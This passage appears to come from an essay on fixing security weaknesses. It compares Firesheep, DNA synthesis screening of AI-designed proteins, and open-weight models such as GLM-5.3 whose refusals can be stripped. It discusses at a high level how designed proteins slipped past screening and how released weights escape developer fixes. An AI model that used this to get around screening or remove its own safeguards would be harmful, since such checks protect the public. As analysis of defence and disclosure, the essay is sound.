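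About 3% of those versions still got through. The figure also depends on predictions, and a protein that looks promising on a computer may not work in a laboratory. Better design tools may produce versions that the updated programs don't detect, so the companies will need to repeat the exercise. Not every supplier screens its orders, and US law did not generally require it when the paper came out, so a customer whom one supplier refuses may find another. Laboratories can also buy machines that make short pieces of DNA on the premises, which would leave some of the screening to the user.

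Even so, this is the most encouraging case for AI, because the repair worked without any change to the AI tools. The protein-design programs are open and nobody can recall them, so the researchers strengthened the next step, where someone with a design on a computer needs a company to turn it into DNA.

### What a repair needs

Both repairs depended on a few operators who controlled the part that had to change. A few large websites held most of the accounts that Firesheep users wanted, and a handful of screening programs check a large share of DNA orders. When these operators updated their systems, they protected everyone who relied on them. Anthropic was in the same position when it retrained Fable 5's filters in June.

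A workable fix also has to exist. Websites had HTTPS, and the screening companies could improve their software within months. The DVD industry controlled new discs but had no fix that existing players could use.

Operators also need a reason to adopt the fix. The websites knew about HTTPS for years but did little until Firesheep embarrassed them. The screening companies sell protection, so a known gap was bad for business. A fix that blocked many honest orders would have been harder to sell, because suppliers would have had to pay people to review those orders.

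Confidential disclosure mattered for DNA screening but not for Firesheep, which Butler released to everyone at once. Secrecy gives operators time to act before attackers learn of a weakness, so it stops being useful once attackers find the weakness themselves. It makes most sense when the harm would be severe and the operators are willing to cooperate. Publicity works better on operators who know about the problem and are ignoring it.

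Released weights don't meet the first of these conditions, because nobody operates all the copies. If Z.ai published a version of GLM-5.3 whose refusals were harder to remove, companies that offer the model to customers might well switch to it, but everyone else could keep the old one. A website could protect its users from Firesheep without the attacker's help, but here the attacker would have to install the repair and has every reason not to.

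A developer has that control only until it releases the weights. In the two weeks that Z.ai held back GLM-5.3, it could still have changed the model for everyone, so a report of a weakness would have been very useful. After a release, others have to protect the things a misuser still needs from them. A software company can fix the flaw that an altered model would exploit, and a DNA supplier can refuse an order whichever model helped to design it.
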